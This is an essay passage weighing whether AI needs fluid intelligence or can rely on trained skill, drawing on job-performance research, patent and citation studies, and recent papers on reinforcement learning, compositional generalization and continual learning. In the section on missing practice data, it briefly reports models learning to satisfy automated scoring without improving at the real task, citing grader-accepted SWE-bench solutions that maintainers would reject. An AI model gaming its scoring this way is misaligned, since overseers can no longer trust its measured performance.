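On average, people do not get worse at their jobs as they age, even though fluid ability declines from early adulthood. In Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review, the correlation between age and job performance was −.01, which Sackett and colleagues left unrevised for lack of information. If jobs relied heavily on fluid ability, performance should decline for most of a career.

One likely reason is that older workers know more. By the rough calculation above, a worker whose ability fell by a full standard deviation would lose about .15 of a standard deviation in performance directly, but could make up for this by gaining a little under half a standard deviation in job knowledge. Another possible reason is that most tasks do not require people's full ability, so a moderate decline does not affect performance.

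Other explanations would make the finding less useful as evidence. People who can no longer keep up may retire early, move to easier work or lose their jobs, and so drop out of the data. Supervisors may rate colleagues they have known for decades leniently. A correlation near zero is also compatible with performance that rises in the first part of a career and falls in the second. Even so, a large, steady decline would be hard to hide across so many jobs.

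Years of experience alone are a poor measure of job knowledge. Sackett and colleagues estimate that years of experience correlate with job performance at only .07, presumably because many people learn most of a job in the first few years.

Researchers studied records of 10,088 people in 31 US military occupations and found that experience made almost no difference to how well the armed forces' entrance test of mathematical and verbal ability predicted performance. If ability helped people only while they were learning a job, the test should have predicted performance less well as slower learners gained experience and caught up. The result counts against a simple version of the advocate's view, in which ability helps people acquire a skill and then becomes irrelevant.

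But the result has at least two possible explanations. Soldiers may keep meeting problems that their training did not cover, so ability continues to matter directly. Or more able soldiers may keep learning faster and so stay ahead in knowledge. It is also unclear whether the result would hold for an electrician after twenty years in the trade, because enlisted personnel often serve for only a few years.

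### What follows for AI

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in a post he labels "informed speculation", argues that jobs with a strong link between mental ability and performance may be the first to be automated. He thinks general ability is roughly the capacity for intellectual processing, which software does best, while social and emotional skills will be harder to replace. He makes an exception for a small elite, such as research physicists, who combine high ability with an unusual kind of creativity. One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that jobs with a strong link require general intelligence and are therefore safe from systems that lack it.

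Neither conclusion follows from the correlations, which only describe how differences in people's fluid intelligence relate to differences in their job performance. Nearly all professional pianists have ten fingers, so the number of fingers does not predict which of them plays best, but a pianist without fingers could not play at all. Similarly, everyone in the studies of job performance had a fair amount of fluid intelligence. We therefore cannot tell from a correlation of .22, or even of zero, whether the job requires no fluid intelligence or an amount that everyone studied had.

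Even a strong correlation between a mental ability and job performance would not prove that a machine needs that ability to do the job. When clerks added columns of figures by hand, a test of mental arithmetic would probably have predicted who made the fewest mistakes. That correlation would have come from the way people do sums. Adding machines later did the sums differently, without any of the other abilities that go with being good at arithmetic in people.

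The path analyses suggest that a similar substitution could happen on a larger scale with AI. People need ability to turn years of study and practice into job knowledge. An AI model gets much of this knowledge from training on far more text and examples than any person could read, so it may not need the same ability to acquire it. If so, ability's indirect effect through knowledge matters less for AI, leaving the direct effect, which may be small. This is the advocate's best argument from research on personnel selection, and it fits the evidence on crystallized ability and age.

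However, a model's expert knowledge does not guarantee the other abilities that human experts have, just as Deep Blue's skill at chess did not. An accountant who passes a professional exam can almost certainly notice that two invoices contradict each other in a way the textbook never mentioned, but a model with the same score may not. Scores on job knowledge tests correlate with job performance at .40 among people, and there is no reason to expect the same correlation for machines.

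Most of the studies also measure ordinary performance. A supervisor's rating reflects months of mostly familiar work and may barely reflect a rare problem, even a serious one. There is slight evidence that ability matters more when people work at their limit. In jobs of medium complexity, Salgado and Moscoso found that ability correlated at .55 with performance on work samples, which are set tasks that workers do as a test, and at only .37 with records of their normal output. But work samples are tests, as ability measures are, and most presumably contain problems that the worker knows how to solve.

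A more direct experiment would compare two AI systems that have the same job knowledge but differ in how well they solve unfamiliar problems. Researchers would give both systems the same months of real work, including the rare and costly cases, and measure how much more the better problem-solver completed. If the two differed only on the unfamiliar cases, fluid intelligence would be worth as much in that job as handling those cases.

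## Whether new problems are combinations of familiar parts

Many problems that look new are new arrangements of things the solver already knows. If nearly all unfamiliar problems at work are of this kind, an AI system that has learned the parts and can combine them may need very little fluid intelligence. Its training coverage could then extend far beyond the cases in its training data. For example, few clients have exactly the same finances, so a tax return can differ from every earlier one, but each step in preparing it can still be routine. Dominski and colleagues divide the work into gathering documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorizing submission.

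The argument requires both that new problems consist of familiar parts and that a system with those parts can combine them correctly. Much of the evidence for the first claim comes from patents and scientific papers. These are a demanding test because inventors and scientists try to produce something new to the world, whereas most workers only face problems that are new to them.

### Invention as recombination

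The economist W. Brian Arthur argues that inventors build new technologies out of existing ones, and that each new technology can then become a component of later ones. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) mentions the inkjet printer, which relies on a technique engineers also use for many other purposes, placing tiny bits of matter very precisely. Arthur also gives a role to natural phenomena. The discovery of X-rays, for example, added a component that no earlier technology contained.

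*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) presents a model of economic growth in which researchers produce new ideas by combining old ones. They can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs from *n* ideas. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on such models, works through an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs prove useful, researchers gain 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, and the 6,076 untried ones yield another 61 ideas. The stock grows fairly steadily for several rounds, but in the sixth there are 153 million pairs to try. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 would cover only 21 million tests.

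Weitzman concludes that the ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than the supply of possible ideas does. His model supports the view that new ideas come from old parts, but it also implies that having those parts is easier than turning them into usable ideas.

Youn and colleagues looked for this pattern in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new in each invention with codes for specific technologies, chosen from a list of about 161,000. Of the patents, 77 percent had at least two codes. About 60 percent introduced a new combination of codes, and the other 40 percent reused an existing one. This ratio held for almost two centuries, even though far fewer new codes appeared after about 1870. Since then, inventors seem to have worked almost entirely with technologies that already had codes.

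The slowdown may partly reflect how the patent office keeps its records. When examiners add a code, they also assign it to every earlier patent that fits. A technology they first recognized in 1950 can therefore appear in the data as a component available in 1870. The count also gives all codes equal weight, so a new component that made thousands of inventions possible counts the same as a new kind of hinge.

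Scientific papers show a similar mixture of old and new. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers and the journals they cited. For each pair of journals, they compared how often papers cited both with how often this would happen by chance. In fewer than 4 percent of papers was the typical pairing rarer than chance. The researchers then calculated how many papers of each type became "hits", meaning that they were in the top 5 percent for citations eight years after publication:

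| Typical pairing | At least a tenth of pairings rarer than chance | Hits per 100 papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More conventional than in most papers | Yes | 9.11 |
| More conventional than in most papers | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional than in most papers | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional than in most papers | No | 2.05 |

The papers most likely to succeed added some unusual pairings to a very familiar base. However, a paper's references show which earlier work scientists drew on, not whether they added a new concept. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton's new calculus helped him find his laws of gravitation, but he presented them in accepted geometry. Someone judging such a work by its references could easily class it as conventional.

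### An insurance claim with three complications

A made-up insurance claim shows what combining familiar parts involves. A pipe bursts in a house, and the repairs cost $40,000. The adjuster finds three complications, each of which she has handled many times:

- An old, slow leak caused $10,000 of the damage, and the policy excludes slow leaks.
- The house would cost $400,000 to rebuild, but the owner insured it for only $300,000. When a house is underinsured, the policy pays the insured fraction of any loss, in this case three quarters.
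- The owner has a second policy on the house for $100,000, from another insurer and with the same rules. Insurers that cover the same loss share it in proportion to the sums insured, so the adjuster's company would pay three quarters.

The adjuster uses retrieval to recall the three rules and find the figures in the file, and combination to put the rules in the right order. She has to subtract the excluded damage before she takes three quarters of the remainder, which gives $22,500. Subtracting it afterwards would give $20,000.

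Applying all three rules would underpay the owner. Her company would pay $30,000 × 3/4 × 3/4, or $16,875. If the other insurer did the same, it would pay $30,000 × 1/4 × 1/4, or $1,875. The owner would then receive $18,750 for $30,000 of covered damage, even though the two policies together insure the full value of the house. The rules for underinsurance and for sharing both reduce the payment because each policy covers only part of the value, so applying both counts this twice. A sensible settlement is $22,500 from her company and $7,500 from the other insurer.

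To notice the overlap, the adjuster has to ask what each rule is for, because neither rule mentions the other. This takes more than retrieving the rules and putting them in order. A model could retrieve the answer if other insurers had met the same overlap and written about it, but otherwise it might need fluid intelligence here. Someone also has to inspect the pipe to work out how much damage the old leak caused, which is neither retrieval nor combination.

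No insurer could train a model on every combination of complications that a claim could involve. If there are 200 common complications, they form 1,313,400 different sets of three. A model will usually have seen the parts of a claim far more often than the particular combination.

### Whether language models combine reliably

*Compositional generalization* is the ability to understand something new or solve a new problem by recombining known parts and rules. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", even if she has never heard it. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn.

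The best-known studies from before 2025 found that language models were bad at combining familiar parts to solve new problems. *Faith and Fate* (2023) concluded that the models matched solution patterns from their training instead of learning general procedures. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names and numbers in 100 school math problems and found that 25 models did worse on the new versions. Adding one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent.

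Later work has weakened the *GSM-Symbolic* result. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models on the changed names and numbers and found a statistically significant difference in only 8. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which explained the difference in half of those 8. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested other changes to the same 100 problems on four models, none of them among today's strongest. The better ones handled rewording well, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant text. But all four did poorly when a problem rested on an impossible premise, often calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

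Subtle changes to a problem by experts can still make a model much less accurate, though the evidence here comes from a single problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on an olympiad problem fell from 70 to 20 percent after such changes, although the right answer stayed the same. The changes exploited mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions, and an unusual insurance claim might differ from a standard one in the same way.

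Recent frontier models are better at combining facts, but still not fully reliable. In *Think Fast* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50 percent on questions that required it to chain five or six steps without writing out any reasoning. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) took hard science questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put ten of them in one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points.

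Li and colleagues think the models fail because they spend too little reasoning on each question. With *k* questions in a prompt, the reasoning per question typically shrank in proportion to *k*<sup>−0.54</sup>, so each of ten questions got about 29 percent of the reasoning it would get alone. Opus 5 cut back much less, by 18 percent with six questions, and lost about one point on the full set. The questions were unrelated, so the experiment measures how models handle several questions at once rather than how well they combine parts. An employer could avoid the problem by asking unrelated questions separately, but the adjuster's three complications belong to one claim and cannot easily be separated.

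Training experiments suggest that combining familiar parts is partly a separate skill. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. Some models practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others practised sequences of them. Practising sequences improved performance on both, but practising single operations did little for sequences. The gap was widest when a model had to compute several results separately and then merge them. The adjuster's claim has a similar structure, since two rules start from the insured value and their results have to be reconciled.

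Models do not need to practice every combination, though. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 percent in one with 30 billion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models learned to build arithmetic expressions with structures they had not practiced, though some structures remained difficult. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training extended to chains of three to five parts only if the model had already seen two-part examples, but it cites another study in which models learned to combine skills after training only on the separate skills. If these results carry over to office work, an insurer might need examples of only some of the 19,900 possible pairs of complications to prepare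 a model for many of the 1.3 million sets of three. That would favor the advocate of trained skill, because models would be acquiring the ability to combine parts through training.

Developers can also reduce the need for a model to generalize by changing the software around it, called a harness. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) consider language models unreliable at compositional generalization. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, they trained one inside a harness that lets it split a long task into short, familiar pieces and pass these to fresh copies of itself. After training on short tasks, the system could handle versions 2 to 64 times longer. In another test, training it to find texts with a similar writing style helped it find similar math problems.

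This approach suits tasks whose pieces can be solved separately. If a harness gave each complication in the insurance claim to a different copy of the model, every copy could apply its rule correctly and the company would still underpay. The model that combined the answers would have to detect the overlap.

### Choosing what to combine

A system that can combine parts still has to decide which ones to use. A set of 266 ideas has about 10<sup>80</sup> possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could try them all. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that to invent is to choose, and that useless combinations never enter the inventor's mind.

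The economics of invention also depends on this ability. Suppose the quality of new combinations follows a bell curve. About one in six will beat a technology one standard deviation above average, but fewer than one in three million will beat one that is five above. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows that growth can still stay steady, because the number of combinations rises fast enough to make up for the falling odds. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that this result assumes researchers can sort through the possibilities at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones.

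Much of the skill of choosing good combinations may be learned, though a skeptic could argue that it requires fluid intelligence. Youn and colleagues estimate that inventors who picked at random would repeat a combination only about once in 10,000 times, whereas 40 percent of actual patents reuse one. Even in the patent on recombinant DNA, a breakthrough, 20 of the 24 technologies came from a single class. Inventors evidently look for combinations close to those that have worked before, and a model trained on past successes could learn to do the same.

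When tests take little time or money, a system can also make up for poor choices by trying many options, as Edison did with thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb. An insurance adjuster cannot try many settlements of the same claim to see which is right. Fluid intelligence is therefore likely to matter most when past successes are a poor guide and each failed attempt is expensive.

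### Problems that need a new concept

Some problems remain unsolved because they require a concept nobody has yet, however well people combine existing ones. Newton's calculus was plausibly such a concept. *OMEGA* (2025) tested something similar on a small scale by training models on separate math skills. The models often scored above 69 percent on each skill, but they did much worse on problems that combined two skills, and scored close to zero on most that called for a new kind of strategy. These results are from mid-2025, and AI systems have made mathematical discoveries since, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

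Outside research, few workers have to invent new concepts. For example, a clerk who receives the first invoices under a new kind of tax has no guidance, but she already knows what a rate, an exemption and a due date are.

### What would count against the argument

Calculus also shows why the argument is hard to refute. In hindsight, one can describe it as a combination of coordinate geometry, infinite series and older methods for finding tangents and areas. Any solution looks like recombination if the parts are small enough. Every novel is a combination of letters, but knowing the alphabet is not enough to write one. The patent data have the same weakness, because examiners can add a missing component to the list after someone has invented it.

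To test the argument fairly, researchers would have to fix the list of parts before anyone solves the problem. With patents, they could take the codes that existed in 1950 and count how many inventions from the following decade those codes could not describe. With an AI model, they could check that it handles each part alone and then give it the whole problem. A study by He et al. did roughly this with small models, and its results count against the strong claim that a system needs only the parts.

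When a model fails on a whole problem, researchers could use hints to find out what it lacks. They would first tell it which parts are relevant. If it then succeeds, it had trouble choosing the parts. If it succeeds only after they also explain how the parts fit together, it had trouble combining them. If it still fails until someone supplies an idea that was not on the list of parts, the problem was not a combination of familiar parts.

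An insurer could try this on a few hundred claims that its system got wrong. The argument would be seriously weakened if many of these claims required an idea that isn't on the list, or if practice on other mixtures of complications didn't make the system better at choosing and combining the listed ideas.

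## How broad training can stand in for adaptation

When a model cannot do an unfamiliar task, its developer can train the next model on that task. People then do the adapting, like the engineer who writes a warehouse arrangement into the invoice software, but the customer still gets a system that does the work. If developers could do this for most tasks in the economy, models would need much less fluid intelligence.

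### From unfamiliar task to trained skill

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A model that an insurer might use would learn what a deductible is and what textbooks say about underinsured houses. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *How to fully automate software engineering* that pretraining was enough to master language but not to produce reliable agents. They work at Mechanize, a startup that builds practice tasks for AI models.

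Next, developers collect demonstrations. Experienced adjusters settle claims while software records which files they open, what they look up and how much they pay, and the model learns to imitate the adjusters.

Engineers then build an environment where the model can practice, with made-up claims, a copy of the insurer's software and an automatic way to score the results. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes three common ways to score. Software can compare an answer with the known correct one, run a program against tests, or pass a free-form answer to a second model trained to judge it. Comparison with a known answer would work for a settlement amount, but a letter to the policyholder would need the second model.

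During reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same claim several times. One widely used method, GRPO, gives each attempt an "advantage", which determines how much more or less likely training makes it:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the model shifts towards what it did in the two successes. If all eight fail, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. With a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, all eight would fail on about 92 percent of claims.

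Demonstrations help because they raise the chance of an early success. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model in a simulated science laboratory. The model succeeded at almost nothing even after extensive training, so they had to train it on expert demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

After a model is released, developers can learn from customers' cases which tasks it still fails. But these cases are of limited use for reinforcement learning because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a deployed model usually makes one attempt at each task, and the attempt comes from an older version than the one in training. An insurer, for example, cannot settle a real claim several ways to see which settlements lead to lawsuits. The developer would have to rebuild the claim as a practice task, unless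 the model could learn directly from experience on the job.

### When slow reasoning becomes trained skill

A model can also produce training material for its successor. Suppose it reasons for an hour about the burst pipe and the two insurers, and works out that the rules for underinsurance overlap with the rules for sharing a loss. An expert confirms the settlement, and the developer trains the next model on the solution. The next model identifies the overlap immediately because it has learned the method that the first model had to work out.

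DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used a loop of this kind. One neural network quickly suggested promising moves, and a slower search explored where they might lead. Training on the program's games against itself taught the network to suggest good moves that it had previously needed the search to find. The stronger network then guided the search better in the next round. A successor, AlphaZero, did the same without starting from human games.

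One way to define the two kinds of intelligence for such systems is by thinking time. Crystallized intelligence is what the system can do with very little thinking, and fluid intelligence is the improvement it gets from thinking longer. Each round of training in the loop turns fluid intelligence into crystallized intelligence, so the boundary between them keeps moving. A correct answer from a finished model isn't enough to tell whether the model worked it out or learned it from an earlier model that did.

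The loop still requires a person or one copy of a model to find each solution the first time. After that, training can give that skill to every later copy, whereas each human apprentice has to learn it again.

The loop also needs reliable feedback. This is easier to get in Go, where a game has a winner, than in law, where a settlement may look right until a court overturns it two years later. If nobody can tell good reasoning from bad, training will lead the model to make the same mistakes faster and more consistently.

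### How much work the common problems make up

Developers would naturally start with the most common problems. Suppose that a line of work contains a million types of problem, and that the frequency of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common type then comes up half as often as the first, and the hundredth comes up a hundredth as often. The share of cases that belong to the *k* most common types is:

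(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

| Types in training | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in effort adds about 16 percentage points to coverage. The first thousand types cover half of all cases, but the last 16 points require another 900,000 types.

Even so, identifying the rare types may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of building practice environments for them. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay on the limits of automated AI research, reports that a Mechanize engineer typically spends a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. At a week per type, 100,000 types would take about 2,000 engineer-years and all one million about 20,000, which a very large company could afford. But the rarest type would come up once in about 14 million cases, so an engineer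 might not know that it exists.

The result depends heavily on the assumed frequencies. If they were proportional to 1 divided by the square of the rank, the first thousand types would cover 99.9 percent of cases. If all types were equally common, the first thousand would cover 0.1 percent. The table also gives every case equal weight, regardless of its value.

So far, the calculation assumes that practice on one type doesn't help with any other. Let *c* be the share of cases that the model practiced and *t* the share of the remaining cases that it can solve anyway because its skill carries over. Total coverage is then:

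*c* + (1 − *c*)*t*

With 10,000 types in training and *t* at one half, coverage is 84 percent, the same as training on ten times as many types with no carryover. If *t* is 0.9, coverage is about 97 percent. How far skill carries over therefore matters as much as how many tasks developers can build. Practice on common problems can make a model worse at rare ones, which would lower *t*.

### Where AI helped customer-support workers most

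Some real work is more concentrated than the made-up example. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who helped small businesses use accounting and payroll software. Two topics accounted for half of their chats, and sixteen accounted for more than 90 percent. But these topics are broad, and a topic such as "payroll and taxes" can include many different problems.

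The company introduced an AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool's supplier had trained it further on past support chats, giving extra weight to chats handled by the best agents. The tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agents decided what to use. On average, agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour.

The tool helped most with moderately rare problems. It shortened chats by about 10 percent for the two most common topics, 14 percent for moderately rare topics and 11 percent for the rarest tenth of chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents already knew how to handle the common problems, while the tool had little data on the rarest and sometimes offered no suggestion. For moderately rare problems, the tool had learned from many cases that an individual agent had seldom or never seen.

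A second comparison supports this explanation. Among topics equally common across the company, the tool shortened chats by 15 percent on topics the agent had seldom handled and by 10 percent on those the agent handled often. The tool helped most with problems that were unfamiliar to the agent but covered by the tool's training, as the advocate of trained skill would expect.

The study measured how much the tool sped up people who remained in charge, so it doesn't show that the tool could have done the job alone. The tool was also much weaker than current models, and the company's product was fairly stable. The most skilled agents came to follow more of the tool's suggestions, even though their work became slightly worse. If they stop devising their own solutions, future versions of the tool will have fewer examples of how to handle new problems.

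### The bet on thousands of practice tasks

Mechanize was founded on the bet that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Its staff accept that current reinforcement learning makes models good at the tasks they practice but unreliable at others. Erdil and colleagues consider this "a data problem, not an algorithms problem", and compare the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980.

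Developers once trained a separate model for each language task. GPT-3 then learned from such varied text that it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect reinforcement learning to produce the same ability once models practice in thousands of varied environments. According to Reed, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar comparison with early language models when an interviewer pressed him.

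Models would have to practice far more. DeepSeek's R1 practiced on about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person roughly six years of nonstop work at five minutes per problem. Barnett and colleagues estimate that using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would require about 10,000 years' worth of tasks.

They propose to get many of these by having models copy existing software. The model receives a detailed specification, and automatic tests check whether its version behaves exactly like the original. But Barnett and colleagues doubt this practice would be enough to automate all labor, because a model could become an excellent programmer without becoming a competent manager.

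Mechanize sells practice environments, so it has a commercial reason to believe that more of them will solve the problem. It predicts that models will become adaptable after enough varied practice, and even learn from their successes and failures at work, which goes beyond claiming that trained skill is enough. If that happened, broad training would have produced something like fluid intelligence.

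### Whether skill carries over between domains

Studies of transfer give mixed results. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains the models had practiced and fell by 3.2 points in others. But results varied widely, and eight of the models did worse even in the domains they had practiced.

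A controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues avoids some of this noise. They trained copies of one small model separately on math, programming and questions that require specialist knowledge of fields such as law, finance and medicine. Training on math also improved programming, but training on math or programming did not help with the specialist questions. The copy trained on specialist questions improved at math but got worse at those questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that math and programming share a structure, while specialist fields have much less in common with one another.

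*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more encouraging results for math. It calculates the accuracy a trained model can be expected to reach, rather than relying only on test scores. Training on math raised this expected accuracy in every other domain tested, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training on writing database queries transferred poorly.

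Liu and colleagues studied longer, multi-step tasks. They trained a model in one of four simulated settings (an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and tested it in the other three. In early experiments, the model improved in the setting it trained in but got worse in the others.

Practice transferred better when the setting contained a lot of information to sort through and required more planning. Realism did not determine which practice transferred best. Sokoban prepared the model for the laboratory better than the household did, even though the household and laboratory tasks are similar. Letting the model reason step by step also improved transfer, and so did adding irrelevant details to a setting. An insurer's practice claims might therefore be more useful if the files included unrelated letters and old receipts.

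Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a model called GLM 4.6 in a more realistic workplace, a simulated customer-support company (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*). Surge reports that the model's success rate on new tasks in the same simulated company rose from 25 to 37 percent, so it still failed almost two thirds of them. Its scores on three outside tests rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points, but at least two of these tests, on retail support and the use of software tools, closely resemble the training tasks.

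Transfer can also depend on how answers are scored. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that practice on ordinary chat requests, scored by a second model, improved math and programming almost as much as practice on math did. Models improved on open-ended requests only when another model judged their answers, and they improved more when the practice requests were also open-ended. A developer who trains a model only on tasks with checkable answers should therefore not expect it to improve as much at writing to an upset policyholder.

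Some apparent transfer is superficial. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on a standard math test rose from 13 to 55 percent after it was trained to imitate worked examples of a different kind of math problem. The first score was low largely because the model had not put its answers in the required format. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65 percent, which is better evidence that reasoning skill carried over.

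Some commentators conclude that reinforcement learning gives a model what looks like strong fluid intelligence on tasks similar to those it practiced. They think this ability fades on other tasks, where the model falls back on the weaker adaptability it got from pretraining. Hu and Liu's results fit this view fairly well. Others reply that practice also teaches general habits, such as dividing up a task and checking each step. If those habits raised a model's reliability from 95 to 99 percent per step, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error would rise from about 8 percent to about 61 percent.

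Most of these experiments used small models and a single domain or setting, so they don't test Mechanize's prediction about thousands of environments. But they give reason to doubt that practice on math and programming alone would prepare a model for most jobs.

### Work that leaves no practice data

Reed argues that for most tasks the necessary practice data don't exist. The internet contains plenty of writing about how to negotiate a deal or run a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing so. Programming is an exception because the code that people publish is itself the work. Reed compares training on text about other tasks to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. As an example, he says Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but doesn't play it especially well.

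Reed's answer to the common reply that future models will need far fewer examples is that this won't help if there are none. He also doubts that simulations can replace the missing examples, because a model that practices in one may learn to satisfy the scoring system without getting better at the real task. For example, he notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. A simulation also can't contain customers' reactions to a product nobody has offered them yet.

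Simulation looks more promising under the "hungry for domain data" hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, developers are running out of general human text and models don't generalize very well, so progress will depend on data from each field. AI would improve fastest where computers can simulate the work or check the results, as in programming and math, or where companies can collect records cheaply, as in many business operations. It would improve more slowly in medicine, where experiments on living bodies take time and money. Better AI systems might ease this limit by writing better simulations.

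Outsiders can't easily judge which occupations have enough data. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had language models score about 19,000 job tasks on the amount of digital training data, the need for unwritten know-how and two other factors. Management, science and engineering were rated the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. Reed would probably dispute the result for management, since having a lot of writing about management is not the same as having a record of managers' decisions and their outcomes.

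Reed mainly argues against the idea that AI systems could become superhuman at everything while isolated in a data center. The argument leaves room for very broad automation later, because companies that use AI would generate the missing records, and AI developers could also run businesses themselves or pay workers to wear cameras. On this view, coverage would spread as fast as companies adopt AI and agree to share their data.

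That speed would differ greatly between kinds of work. The customer-support study alone drew on 3 million chats, but a company might negotiate one merger in a decade and not learn for years whether it was a good idea.

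## Learning on the job and keeping up with new work

A model trained on every job that exists today would still meet unfamiliar work, because each employer has its own software, clients and unwritten rules, and new kinds of work keep appearing. People handle both by learning on the job. AI researchers call the equivalent in models *continual learning*, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a new full training run.

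### Knowledge that only one firm has

Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that companies cannot use language models as employees mainly because the models lack continual learning. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. A new employee might start no better but would improve with his feedback. A model could pick up his taste after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

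Patel doubts that written instructions can replace learning on the job. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. He argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

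A developer could train a model for each local task, but this may take more work than it saves. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel replies that the training would cover only one small task and one laboratory's way of preparing slides, while her job contains many such tasks that change from day to day. Suppose she spends ten minutes a day on the dots, or 40 hours in a year of 240 working days. If an engineer needs a 40-hour week to build the training, it saves no time overall in the first year, and the laboratory may change how it prepares slides before the second.

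Patel distinguishes learning on the job from raw intelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's essay that many people would count the speed of such learning as part of intelligence. Chollet's definition also counts it, because it measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. Patel's argument is therefore close to the skeptic's, except that the missing ability works over months instead of minutes.

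### Long context, notes and frequent retraining

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that a model can read a great deal of local material before it starts work. He said that users of Anthropic's programming agent seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, because it learns what it needs by reading the company's code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of past work. Amodei took this as support for his view that reading such a record, where one exists, can replace months of learning.

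Both points seem right, so a lot depends on how much local knowledge leaves a record. Nobody wrote down the arrangement for a clerk to pay half of an invoice immediately, but an agent could infer it from the forty invoices in the accounts that were paid in two halves. A video editor's sense of what bores her employer leaves fewer traces, though Amodei suggests that an AI could study past edits and ask the staff questions.

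A model's *context window*, the amount of text it can consider at once, limits this approach. Amodei estimated that a million tokens (words or pieces of words) would take a person days or weeks to read. If a million tokens correspond to a week of work, six months would require about 26 million. Patel objected that context windows had grown little since 2023 and that users report worse results with very long ones. Amodei considers this an engineering problem of training models on longer texts and finding enough chip memory to run them.

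Developers could also retrain models more often. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that in the scenario developers add a round of training every week, and later every day, using more and more data from real jobs. Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. He says current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regards these as differences of degree. He thinks a little extra training would probably fix the models' problems with Patel's podcast tasks, though no company had made this easy for customers.

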